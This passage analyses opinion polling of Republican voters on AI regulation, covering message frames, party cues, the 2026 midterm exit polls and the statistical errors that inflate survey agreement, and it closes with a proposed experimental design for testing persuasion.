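Here 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer that splits evenly, and 0.03 is the three-point effect. The other two numbers set how often the study may find an effect that doesn't exist or miss one that does. Testing four frames and a control group would take about 22,000 Republicans. For a six-point effect, 5,500 would be enough. Telling apart two frames that both work is harder, because the difference between them is usually smaller than the effect of either one.

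Such a study would be expensive but possible. The Maryland program reached nearly 20,000 adults in about a month of battleground polling. If 43% of them were Republicans or leaned Republican, as in Pew's national figures, an experiment of that size would have about 1,700 in each of five groups, enough to detect effects of about five points. A national sample of 1,000 adults, split the same way, would have fewer than 90 Republicans in each group and could detect only very large effects.

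### The four frames side by side

Until someone runs that experiment, advocates have to combine different kinds of evidence, which the table shows in separate columns. The first results column shows agreement, which is high for every frame. The second compares each frame with other arguments, and the third lists the best evidence that the frame changes what people think.

| Frame | What Republicans agree with | How it does against other arguments | Evidence that it changes minds |
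|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe and loss of control | 83% of Republicans want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI (AI Policy Institute) | Extinction scored lowest overall; weapons messages did better, especially among Trump voters (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*) | Warnings raised concern about catastrophe among all participants (Hoes and Gilardi); conservatives reacted well to the break-in story, but without a control group (Engagious) |
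| China and national security | 67% of Republicans would ban all AI chip sales to China (American Compass) | Seismic did not test it; Trump voters put helping displaced workers ahead of outcompeting the world, 50% to 24% (Blue Rose Research) | Republican support for limits on AI fell 16 points after questions about China, without a control group (America's New Majority Project) |
| Harm to children | 96% of Trump voters would ban chatbots from sexual conversations with minors (Institute for Family Studies) | High overall, with the most consistent scores (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*) | Republican-aligned voters said that a candidate's support for liability would win them over, a forecast of their own behavior (Toscano and Stone) |
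| Job loss and distrust of companies | 72% of Republicans are concerned that AI will eliminate jobs in some professions (Ipsos) | Jobs scored highest overall and inequality low (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*) | Populist videos about AI raised support for Democrats, not for a particular AI rule (Blue Rose Research) |

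## Party loyalty, messengers and votes

The studies above vary the argument but not the person making it, and many voters judge a bill partly by who supports it. A party cue is information about which politician or party backs a position, and people may use it instead of judging the position itself. This can be sensible, because a Republican with no time to study AI testing learns something about a bill from knowing that a senator she trusts wrote it. But the same bill, supported by the same argument, could also gain or lose Republican support when a different politician endorses it.

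Cues should matter most on issues that voters don't already connect with their party, and AI is still one of them. In July 2026, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, 23% agreed with the Republicans and 22% with the Democrats, according to Pew Research Center (2026).

Republicans also haven't applied their usual view of regulation to AI. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), a November survey of 2,257 likely voters, asked whether they worried more about too much regulation or too little. Among Republicans, 61% worried about too much regulation of business in general and 25% about too little, but for AI the figures were 24% and 62%. Republican leaders who want light regulation of AI could therefore appeal to most of their voters' worry that business in general will be regulated too much.

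### A poll of Republicans that named Trump

On May 8–10, 2026, Morning Consult surveyed 750 Republican voters for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safeguards. The sample excluded independents who lean Republican, and the margin of error was four points. Several questions described Trump as considering or favoring safeguards. The table shows results from Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll* (2026).

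| Proposal | Does the question name Trump? | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards to stop uncontrolled AI agents from undermining the financial system or economy | Yes | 89% |
| Independent audits to check that AI companies' systems are secure | No | 85% |
| Power for the government to delay the release of a dangerous AI system | No | 81% |
| A deal in which Trump makes China accept American rules on AI | Yes | 77% |
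| Federal tests for national security risks before release | Yes | 77% |
| Security tests required by law, not voluntary tests or none | No | 71% |

The proposals linked to Trump did about as well as the others, but the order of the questions means this doesn't show that his name made no difference. Respondents read in the second question that Trump was considering tests, and in the third that he wanted safeguards. All the questions in the table that don't name him came later, so a loyal Republican could have supported audits because she thought they were part of the president's plan.

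Each question that named Trump also contained an argument about danger, such as national security or a threat to the economy. Someone who said yes might have found the argument convincing, liked the policy anyway, or wanted to support Trump. These reasons are hardest to separate in the question about China, which described Trump facing China across a table and making it "agree to American rules", including rules to keep terrorists from using AI to build biological weapons. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, only 49% of Republicans wanted to work with other countries on shared safety standards. Trump's name may explain part of the 28-point gap between the two questions, but so may the promise of an American victory and the lack of any opposing argument.

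The poll also asked Republicans to choose between quotations from two Trump officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had promised to make sure "that things stay safe", while David Sacks, by then a former adviser, wanted to "let the private sector cook". Republicans preferred Bessent's statement by 71% to 12%, with 17% unsure. Both men had worked for Trump, so loyalty to him didn't clearly favor either answer. But Bessent was still in office, and respondents had just read two questions in which Trump leaned toward safeguards, so some may have chosen Bessent because they took his view to be the president's.

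To measure how much of the support depends on Trump, Morning Consult could have told a random half of the sample that "President Trump" was considering the tests, and the other half that "the federal government" was. If 77% of the first half and 62% of the second supported them, Trump's name would account for about 15 points of support. With 375 people in each half, a gap of more than six or seven points would be unlikely to arise by chance.

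A pollster would have to vary both the speaker and the argument to learn which matters more. One group might read that Trump wants tests to stop Chinese hackers, another that he wants tests to protect children, and two more groups would read the same arguments without his name. Another two groups could read them from a Democrat, which would show whether a Democratic endorsement lowers Republican support. No published experiment appears to have varied the endorser of an AI policy in this way. Toscano and Stone randomly varied a candidate's party, but they measured support for the candidate, not the policy.

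Republican support for caution on AI does not depend entirely on mentioning Trump. In June 2026, Narrative Strategies asked whether the United States needed to move quickly on AI to lead the world, or carefully to understand and manage its risks. The question named no politician, and 62% of the 458 Republicans surveyed chose "carefully" while 33% chose "quickly".

### One issue, with and without party labels

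The Demand Progress survey came closest to testing party cues on AI. It included questions about blocking state AI laws with and without party labels. The first question, which mentioned neither party, described a bill in Congress that would stop states from regulating AI. Republicans said by 47% to 41% that states should be allowed to regulate it.

In a later question, respondents learned that Republicans wanted to put this policy into the annual defense bill, that Democrats opposed it, and what each party argued. This time Republicans took their party's side by 44% to 32%. Democrats moved the other way, from favoring letting states regulate by 57% to 30% to backing their own party's position by 65% to 16%.

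Party cues would produce this pattern, but the labels weren't the only change. The second question was about what belongs in a military funding bill, and its Republican argument appealed to national security. Either difference could have moved Republicans without the party labels. About 400 of the original respondents also did not answer the second question. Even with the labels, fewer than half of Republicans sided with their party, and a quarter were unsure.

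Republicans were more united on questions about the fight in Congress. If the fight delayed the defense bill, 64% would blame Democrats and 16% would blame their own party. These questions mostly measured party loyalty, and a Republican who wanted states to regulate AI could still blame Democrats for delaying military funding.

### Partisans after the 2024 election

Opinion also shifted when the presidency changed parties. Since April 2024, an automated survey has asked 11 Americans a day, recruited through the online platform Prolific, how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". In *Support for AI Development*, the sociologist Jason Jones (2026) reports answers from 8,551 people up to the end of May 2026, on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree).

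Average support among all respondents fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the last 30. From December 2024, the month after Trump won the election, average support was higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Trump did not take office until January, so nothing his administration did could have caused the start of this change.

Jones suggests that partisans may like powerful new technology more when their own party will control the government. He also suggests that Republicans may have liked AI more as it became more commercial, and that Democrats may have liked it less as they came to associate it with Elon Musk. The data don't show which explanation is right. With about 330 respondents a month, split between the parties and independents, even the date of the crossover is uncertain. The parties' trends differed by more than chance would explain, but a single election is a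 poor test of whether partisans' views of AI depend on who holds power.

Other surveys partly support the first explanation. After Trump replaced Biden, Republicans became more confident in the government's ability to regulate AI and more supportive of testing it before use, while Democrats moved the other way on both. Republicans therefore seem to have become more willing both to develop AI and to let the government check it. Greater trust in the people in charge would explain both changes, but a changed view of AI's dangers would explain only one.

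If so, some of this support could disappear under a Democratic president. Advocates who want a law to last would need Republicans who support testing no matter who runs it.

### Trump as the messenger

AI executives failed as messengers to conservatives in the Engagious dial tests, and Trump is the obvious alternative. In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, published after the midterms, Trump's former press secretary argued for using his name (Spicer, 2026). He urged the party to write Trump's AI accord into law so that it could win the issue by 2028. This would let Republicans vote for AI rules without appearing to break with the president.

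The approach depends on Trump keeping his position. Within six months he went from ordering a legal campaign against state AI laws to considering federal tests of new models, and voters who followed him through that change could follow him if he reversed it. Using his name may also reduce support among other voters, as Harris voters' lower support for White House safety tests suggests.

Democrats, meanwhile, have been linking the issue to their own party. *The AI Election* (2026), by the advocacy group Tech Oversight, counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which paid Democratic messages attacked the technology industry or called for holding it accountable. It found only two ads mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. Most of the new messages connected technology companies and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington, though some warned about AI's dangers or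 promised to protect children. Many tied a Republican opponent to a named billionaire.

Some Democrats also warn that AI could cause a catastrophe. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said in his victory speech that the AI built by Silicon Valley's leaders "risks human extinction" (McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, 2026, *Big Tech goes down with GOP*). Republican voters who spent the autumn watching ads that call their party's candidates servants of Big Tech may hear the next warning about AI companies as another attack on their party. Nobody has measured whether that happened, and Republican critics of the industry such as Hawley give these voters a way to agree with the warnings without siding with Democrats.

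### How high voters rank AI

Votes also depend on how important voters consider an issue. In polling by Navigator, a progressive research project, the share who named AI as a priority rose from 7% to 21%.

The 21% looks larger than it is because each of the about 1,000 registered voters in a wave picks the five issues they think the president and Congress should focus on (Navigator Research, *Navigator Update 12.18.2025*, 2025). In the December 2025 wave, the leading issue got 57%, and 21% would have put AI eleventh out of 21 issues.

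Fewer voters pick AI when polls let them name fewer issues. In The Argument's poll, 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and in an October NBC News poll, 3% called AI data centers the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). In January 2026, Blue Rose Research found that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance but had risen more than any other over the previous year. These figures cover voters of all parties, and Republicans probably rank AI no higher.

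### The 2026 exit poll

Exit pollsters interview people who have just voted, and now also interview early voters by telephone and online. For the 2026 midterms, NBC planned interviews outside more than 450 polling places in 15 states with competitive Senate races, and the national sample was expected to exceed 75,000 voters, according to The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026).

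In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, and this group voted Democratic by 65% to 33%. CBS News also reported that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. Both reports may be based on the same poll, because the networks shared one exit poll in 2025 (CBS News, 2025).

The Democrats' 32-point lead in this group is less impressive because they also led in the election as a whole. Women voted Democratic by 19 points and men by two, according to KJZZ's *Latinos, young voters and other demographic groups fueled Democrats' big wins* (2026), which implies an overall lead of about 11 points. Knox's *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (2026) reports that voters in NBC's exit poll preferred Democrats on every issue except immigration.

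If 33% of the 56% who called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor voted Republican, they made up about 18% of the electorate. Republicans won roughly 44% of the vote, so about four in ten of their voters gave the issue that much weight and still voted Republican.

To see why an exit poll can't show that AI caused votes, imagine three people who voted for a Democrat and called AI and data centers a major factor:

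- The first has voted for Democrats all her life and also dislikes the data center near her town.
- The second switched parties because his bills went up, and he blames a data center for part of the increase.
- The third had planned to vote Republican until she decided that her congressman was too close to AI companies.

AI changed only the third person's vote, but all three give the same answer in the poll. Pollsters interviewed each of them once, after the decision, and nobody can observe how they would have voted if AI had never come up. People also tend to explain a choice with reasons they have heard recently, and this reason had been in Democratic ads for months.

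Anger with Trump could explain both answers, since a voter who is angry with him may oppose the data centers he promotes and also vote against his party. CBS News' *exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump and found that voters who thought the economy was bad backed Democrats. When CNN asked voters for their top issue, 39% named the economy, 32% democracy and 14% immigration. The remaining 15% named health care, foreign policy or crime, so none named AI.

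The question also combined AI with data centers, and Reason argues that voters mainly fear data centers will raise electricity prices. Voters with that fear may have no view on whether a company should test its models. The word "factor" also doesn't show whether a voter supports or opposes data centers, so someone who wanted one for the jobs could also call the issue crucial.

Exit polls also miss everyone who stayed home, and in the J.L. Partners study far more of Trump's 2024 voters stayed home than switched to Democrats. If anger about AI lost Republicans votes among their own supporters, it may have done so mainly by keeping them home.

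### Did AI decide any races?

Several people in both parties thought AI had mattered in the election. In December 2025, Brad Littlejohn of American Compass told NOTUS that Democrats would "score some wins off of AI backlash". Many candidates who campaigned against technology companies or data centers then won, including Democrats in Texas and Ohio. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) notes that Republican Senator Darline Graham lost in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points, after a campaign group linked to the AI industry spent $4.8 million in the race. Republican consultant Evan Swarztrauber was more cautious, telling McHugh and colleagues that the war with Iran was among voters' top concerns, but that his party's association with "runaway AI" wasn't helping.

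Democrats won almost everywhere that year, though, so almost any theme they used will appear on a list of winners. A better comparison is between Democrats who emphasized the issue and those who didn't, and Reason reports that those who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse. Campaign operatives from both parties had told the *New York Post* that attacks on data centers were performing poorly. Neither point is conclusive, since Democrats may have run these ads in harder races, and Reason suggests that the attacks stopped working because Republicans had also turned against data centers. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, wrote after the election that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

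Those ballot measures are the clearest case of people voting on the issue itself. The side opposed to data centers won 39 of 41 local measures, most of which proposed bans, pauses or tighter zoning. Voters could support a ban without abandoning their party, which they can't do when choosing between a Democrat and a Republican. But the votes were held where data centers were already controversial, and none was about the safety of AI models.

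CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. About 6% of Republican voters chose a Democrat, compared with 5% in 2024, according to The National Memo's *Beyond Midterm's 'Blue Wave,' Voter Perceptions Of Both Parties Are Changing* (2026).

In the Demand Progress survey a year earlier, 40% of Republicans said they would be less likely to vote for a member of Congress who supported blocking state AI laws, and 35% said they would be more likely. This near-even split is similar to the neutral national result in Toscano and Stone's candidate experiment.

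So far the evidence supports Byron Donalds, who doubted that voters would turn against Republicans over preemption, more than Chapin Fay, who warned party leaders about it. But Fay's warning was about voters in general, especially young ones, not only committed Republicans. In November, Republicans won 38% of independents and lost voters under 30 by 48 points. AI may have contributed to those losses, but nobody has separated its effect from the effects of prices, Trump and the war.

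## Sources of error in these polls

Several common errors in AI polls make agreement look higher than it is, while chance can move a figure in either direction. Readers need to know the usual size of each error to judge whether 83% agreement, or a five-point gap between the parties, means much.

### Agreement and one-sided questions

Some people agree with almost any statement a pollster offers. They may want to be polite, have no view of their own, or be hurrying to finish. Survey researchers call this acquiescence bias, and it raises the share of people who agree with a statement, whichever side the statement takes.

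YouGov measured the bias from agree/disagree questions in Britain by giving random groups different versions of a question about the war in Ukraine. Asked whether they agreed that the government was not doing enough to help, 22% agreed, and 24% did when the wording included "or disagree". Only 17% said "too little" when they could also choose "too much" or "about the right amount". The agree/disagree format therefore added five to seven points, on a subject most people already had views on.

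Including a reason in the question can raise support further. In another experiment, YouGov asked neutrally whether the UK should withdraw from or stay in the European Convention on Human Rights, and 20% chose withdrawal. When a statement said the UK should leave to control its borders better, 38% agreed. A statement with a reason to stay raised support for staying from 48% to 61%. These gains of 18 and 13 points include some acquiescence, since both statements used the agree/disagree format and the neutral question did not. Many of the extra supporters had probably been undecided, as nearly a third of people took neither side on the neutral question, compared with about a fifth on the others.

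Few voters follow AI policy closely, which makes it more like the convention than the war. In the Common Sense Media poll, a one-sided mention of children raised Republican opposition to the moratorium on state AI laws by 18 points too.

A question can also leave out answers that some respondents would choose. In its May 2026 poll of 750 Republicans, Morning Consult asked how the government should approach risky AI systems. Half chose a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses for new medicines, 41% chose government approval before release, and 9% chose "neither". The first two options are nearly the same policy, since the FDA also has to approve a medicine before a company can sell it. People who preferred voluntary tests could only choose "neither", and people without an opinion had no answer to choose. An advocate who added the first two figures therefore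 couldn't reliably conclude that 91% of Republicans want the government to vet AI.

Two questions earlier, 29% of the same respondents had chosen voluntary tests or no testing standards. About a fifth of the sample must therefore have picked a compulsory process when the answer they preferred was no longer offered. The question in between may have encouraged this, because it invited them to agree that "Big Tech" should not be allowed to police itself, and 82% did.

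Pollsters' main defense against criticism of one-sided wording is the forced choice. When the AI Policy Institute asked respondents to choose between standards led by companies and standards led by the government, 61% of Republicans chose the government. In a Morning Consult poll, 82% of Republicans said Big Tech should not police itself. The samples differ, but one would expect a large drop when a question removes a loaded phrase and includes the opposing view as an answer.

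The AI Policy Institute also asked about federal oversight in eight different wordings. Support ranged from 59% to 78% among all voters, with supporters always outnumbering opponents by at least five to two, and from 61% to 77% among Republicans. These results are better evidence of majority support than any single figure, and they suggest that wording affects the size of the majority more than whether there is one.

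The institute's eight questions are a weaker test than they look because they describe different policies, so the 19-point range combines differences in wording with differences in substance. The institute says it used split-sample experiments, in which random groups see different versions of a question. But its crosstabs list at least 1,006 of the 1,007 respondents for each of the eight questions, so almost all respondents appear to have answered all eight. People who had supported oversight once may have kept supporting it to be consistent. None of the eight questions let respondents say there was already enough regulation, an option the Annenberg survey offered.

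### Opinions formed on the spot

Many respondents answer questions about policies they have never thought about. The AI Policy Institute asked about permanently establishing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal testing office, in law. Only 16% of Republicans were unsure, although most had probably never heard of the office before reading a paragraph about it. Their answers are sincere reactions to that paragraph, and a different paragraph might have produced different answers.

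The information a poll gives respondents can shift their answers in either direction. In the New Majority survey, Republican support for limits on AI fell 16 points within a few minutes, after respondents read about China. When the Institute for Family Studies asked a brief question about blocking state AI laws, a third of Trump voters said they were unsure. A long explanation leads some of these voters to support or oppose the idea, but their new opinions may be weakly held.

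Respondents' tendency to agree with whatever statement they are shown can't by itself produce a majority for a claim they find extreme. YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* (2026) reports reactions to five statements about AI, shown without saying who made them. Majorities agreed with four, including a hopeful one from Google's chief executive (65%) and the pope's claim that AI cannot know what love or friendship means (83%). Only 22% agreed with the fifth, that everyone on Earth would die if anybody built a superintelligence, and 50% disagreed.

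### What the margin of error covers

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey had 1,007 respondents and a stated margin of error of 4.2 points. For a simple random sample of that size, the margin would be:

1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,007) ≈ 3.1 points

The institute's margin of error is 1.36 times the simple one because of weighting. A pollster who has too few of one group counts each of its members more heavily, and the result then depends on fewer people. The institute's 1,007 respondents therefore give about as much precision as 545 people drawn at random. One reason, according to the crosstabs, is that the 245 people who had not voted for Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024 were a quarter of the sample but were weighted down to about 7% of the result. Langer Research Associates, a polling firm, warns that many published polls don't adjust their margins for weighting and so understate them. The institute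 evidently did adjust its margin.

The 339 Republicans have a wider margin. With the same adjustment, it is 1.36 × 5.3, or about 7 points. A comparison with the 362 Democrats includes the errors of both groups, which combine as squares:

√(7.2² + 7.0²) ≈ 10 points

These figures are for answers near 50%, and the margin shrinks somewhat as agreement approaches 100%. They are also approximate, because weighting may have affected the two parties differently.

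Export controls, at 11 points, is the only one of the fifteen items in the institute's chart of party differences with a gap wider than 10 points. The survey is too small to establish the institute's claim that the differences are negligible. It found a two-point gap on a formal review process, but the true gap could be anywhere from about 12 points in the same direction to about 8 in the other.

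Even the 11-point gap could be due to chance. If the parties had identical views on all fifteen items, and answers to different items were unrelated, the probability that at least one gap would pass the usual significance test would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. The gap on export controls is still probably real, because the institute's January poll and the American Compass survey also found Republicans more supportive than Democrats.

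The 17-point gap on a temporary ban, which the chart omits, is too large to dismiss as the luckiest of many comparisons.

**Two frames, one group of people.** Comparing two messages requires a different calculation when the same people rate both. Someone who likes both messages raises both scores and provides no information about which is better. Only people who like one and not the other affect the gap. Franklin (2002), in *The ‘Margin of Error’ for Differences in Polls*, points out that the margin pollsters usually report does not apply to differences. For two ratings from the same *n* people, it is:

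1.96 × √[(a + b − (a − b)²) / n]

Here *a* is the share convinced only by the first message and *b* the share convinced only by the second. Suppose that 75% of 400 Republicans find a message about China convincing and 70% find one about children convincing. If 10% are convinced only by the China message and 5% only by the children message, the five-point gap has a margin of 3.8 points and is probably real. If those shares are instead 25% and 20%, the gap is still five points but its margin is 6.6, so it could easily be chance. Weighting would widen both margins. Toplines don't normally include the overlap, so a reader who sees only 75% and 70% can't tell which case applies.

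The same formula gives the margin of error for one answer's lead over another on a single question, where *a* and *b* are the shares choosing each answer. In the Morning Consult poll, the FDA-style review led government approval by nine points, with a margin of error of about seven points.

### Who answers in an opt-in panel

All these margins assume the pollster drew people at random, but the AI Policy Institute used opt-in panels, whose members get a small reward for each survey. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026) quotes the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, as calling a margin of sampling error for such samples "misleading". The association's code allows other measures of precision if the pollster explains the model behind them. The margins of 7 and 10 points are therefore better read as minimums.

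Some people who sign up for online polls make no effort to answer truthfully. *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues, 2020) compared more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources. It classed 4% to 7% of respondents in the opt-in sources as bogus, compared with 1% in two panels that recruit from random samples of home addresses. Bogus respondents tend to give positive answers, so their errors don't cancel out. Among them, 78% approved of Trump's performance and 84% approved of Barack Obama's health care law. They raised the share saying the country was headed in the right direction by two percentage points in the opt-in survey panels and by four in a sample of people who do small paid tasks online.

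A newer study, *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), surveyed 11,114 adults in November 2024. The respondents came from Cint, the company that also supplied the AI Policy Institute's panels. The survey included four trap questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. Ten percent of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used a social media platform that does not exist. In all, 18% answered yes to at least one of the four.

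Respondents who said yes to nearly everything claimed, by a 30-point margin, to have voted for Trump. In an earlier study that asked about the 2020 election, most such respondents claimed to have voted for Joe Biden, so Mercer suggests that many of them just name the winner. In opt-in polls since 2024, "Trump voters" may therefore include more of these respondents than "Harris voters" do.

Respondents who say yes to everything have a modest effect on a poll of Trump voters. If they make up 7% of a sample and split 65–35 for Trump, they account for about 9% of the people recorded as his voters and 5% of those recorded as his opponent's. They would add four or five points to agreement with a statement that half of real Trump voters accept, and less than two points if 80% accept it. This error alone cannot explain why more than 80% of Republicans want an off switch, but it could make an even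 split look like a majority.

Pollsters reply that they screen for careless answers. The AI Policy Institute gave less weight to respondents who failed attention checks. Such checks vary in quality, and 84% of the bogus respondents in the study by Kennedy and colleagues passed one that told them to choose "Silver". Mercer compared three other methods:

| Screening method | Sample removed | Remaining respondents who said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | Average gain for an answer listed first |
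|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 7 points |
| Trap questions about unlikely experiences | 18% | 1% | 3 points |
| Automated checks before the survey | 48% | 2% | 4 points |
| Matching names and addresses to a voter file | 64% | 12% | 9 points |

Voter file matching, which campaign pollsters often use, made the data worse because it removed many honest people who would not give their name and address. Trap questions worked best on both measures and removed the fewest people.

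The last column matters for forced choices because careless respondents tend to pick the first option. In the AI Policy Institute's crosstabs, the lighter-touch option comes first in all five forced choices about federal oversight. If respondents saw the options in that order, carelessness would have lowered support for oversight, so it couldn't explain the majorities in favor.

AI may be making fake answers harder to catch. Langer cites a 2026 study that found evidence of AI bots in 6% to about 20% of cases in several panels and 41% in another. Langer also describes a 2024 British survey on churchgoing in which YouGov later identified fraudulent respondents who had shifted the main result by a few points.

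The AI Policy Institute's other defense is that YouGov repeated some of the institute's questions in 2023 and got similar results. This makes a fault in one panel less likely. But YouGov's panel is also opt-in, and repeating a question word for word repeats any bias in the wording. Random samples are a better check. Fox News polls that used them also found large Republican majorities for caution, so those majorities can't result only from the use of opt-in panels.

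### People who leave or join the party

The group of people who identify as Republicans changes slightly from one year's poll to the next. Suppose 50 of 100 Republicans are worried about AI. If ten people leave the party because they are angry with Trump, and eight of them were worried, 42 of the remaining 90 are worried. The share falls from 50% to 47% although nobody has changed their mind about AI. Newcomers who like both Trump and AI would lower the share further.

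Changes in who identifies as or leans Republican could account for part of the fall in concern about AI in Pew's polls, but are unlikely to account for all of it. The share of Republicans and leaners who were more concerned than excited about AI fell from 59% in 2023 to 49% in 2026. For departures alone to cause this, a fifth of the group would have had to leave, all of them more concerned than excited. If one in ten left and as many joined, all of the leavers and none of the newcomers would have had to be more concerned than excited.

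Pollsters can partly correct for changes in who identifies as Republican. YouGov weights its samples to the party mix of November 2024, using the answers panel members gave at the time. This keeps the makeup of the whole sample steady, but people who have since left the party can still go uncounted as Republicans if the tables use current party. Grouping people by their 2024 vote is more stable, although some people misreport that vote. Annenberg's method is stronger because most of its respondents took part in both rounds.

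### Unpublished results

A sponsor that runs several surveys and publishes only the most favorable one will mislead readers even if each survey is sound. Suppose an advocacy group asks five separate samples of 339 Republicans the same question, each with a margin of error of seven points. The highest result will be about four points above the true figure on average, through chance alone. If the group also tries five wordings, it can choose the most favorable of those as well. Private surveys leave no public record, so nobody can say how often this happens in polling on AI.

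Error in sponsored polls favors the sponsor, and the technology industry has the same incentive as its critics to get favorable results. Morning Consult has polled for both sides. In its poll for TechNet, 71% of voters preferred one national AI policy, and in its poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 71% of Republicans wanted the law to require security tests. Both results can be accurate, and each sponsor can quote the one that supports its position.

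Sponsors can also be selective in how they describe a survey they publish. In a heading in its report, the AI Policy Institute wrote that every oversight measure it tested "clears 65%" among Republicans. But several measures had less support than that in its own crosstabs, and shared international standards got only 49%. To its credit, the institute published the full wording and results, which made it possible to check the claim.

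Pollsters with no bill to promote also find Republican majorities for regulation. This is good evidence that the majorities exist, but weaker evidence of how large they are. Republican support for more regulation was about 60% in the Annenberg and Georgia polls, while advocates tend to quote figures near 80%. Most of that difference probably comes from the questions, since those behind the advocates' figures usually describe an appealing safeguard or offer a weak alternative.

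### From a survey answer to a vote

Message tests also overstate persuasion when the effect fades. The tests on Republicans recorded reactions during or just after a message. Over the following weeks, people forget some of it, hear the other side and return to older loyalties. Campaigns can repeat a message, which may slow the fading, but so can their opponents. Nobody has measured how quickly the effects of AI messages fade among Republican voters, so there is no reliable way to adjust the results.

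Messages are also harder to rank because their effects may fade at different rates. A shocking story about a chatbot might have a large effect that soon disappears, while a duller argument about jobs might last because layoffs in the news keep reminding people of it. A test that ends after ten minutes would then rank the chatbot story higher, even though the jobs argument has the more lasting effect.

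Polls also introduce error when they ask whether a position makes someone "more likely" or "less likely" to support a candidate. The answers show the direction of a change but not its size, so a loyal Republican whose chance of voting Republican drops from 99% to 98% can truthfully say "less likely". People also use the question to show that they dislike a policy, even if it would never change their vote. In the Demand Progress survey, 40% of Republicans said they would be "less likely" to support a candidate who favored blocking state AI laws, but a year later only about 6% of Republican voters chose a Democrat. This is not a direct test, because few of them faced a choice that depended on AI, but it suggests that "less likely" usually means something much weaker than switching parties.

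### A test that would avoid these faults

Suppose researchers want to know which frame raises Republican support for a bill that requires an outside laboratory to test powerful AI models before release. They could run the study in this order:

1. **Publish the plan first.** The researchers post the messages, the main question and the analysis, and promise to release the results whatever they are. Sponsors on opposite sides could pay for the study jointly, and each could write its own side's arguments.
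2. **Recruit at random and fix the group.** They draw Republicans and leaners from a voter file or an address-based panel, and keep them in the study under the party they named at the start. If they can only afford an opt-in panel, they run a smaller random sample beside it, a check that the research firm SSRS describes in *How machine learning and a parallel probability sample can help*.
3. **Screen before anyone reads a message.** Trap questions come first. Removing people who fail a check after the message could make the groups unequal, because some messages may hold attention better than others.
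4. **Assign messages by chance.** Each person reads about catastrophe, China, children, jobs or, in the control group, something unrelated to AI. Each frame has several versions, so that one badly written message can't sink it, and none names a politician. A random half of each group also reads the strongest reply from the other side.
5. **Ask everyone the same forced choice.** Respondents can require the tests even if they delay American products while China continues, let companies decide for themselves, or say they are not sure. The order of the first two answers varies at random.
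6. **Return a month later.** The researchers repeat the question without repeating the message. They also show two candidates who differ on prices, immigration and AI, with the positions assigned at random, and ask which one the respondent would vote for.

Detecting a two-point effect takes nine times as many people as detecting a six-point effect, or about 9,800 in each group instead of 1,100. Asking everyone about the bill some weeks before the study would reduce the number needed, because people's earlier answers predict much of what they say later. With a correlation of 0.7 between the two answers, about 5,000 people per group would be enough. A study of all four frames and a control group would then take 25,000 Republicans, and a first study with two frames and a control group would take 15,000.
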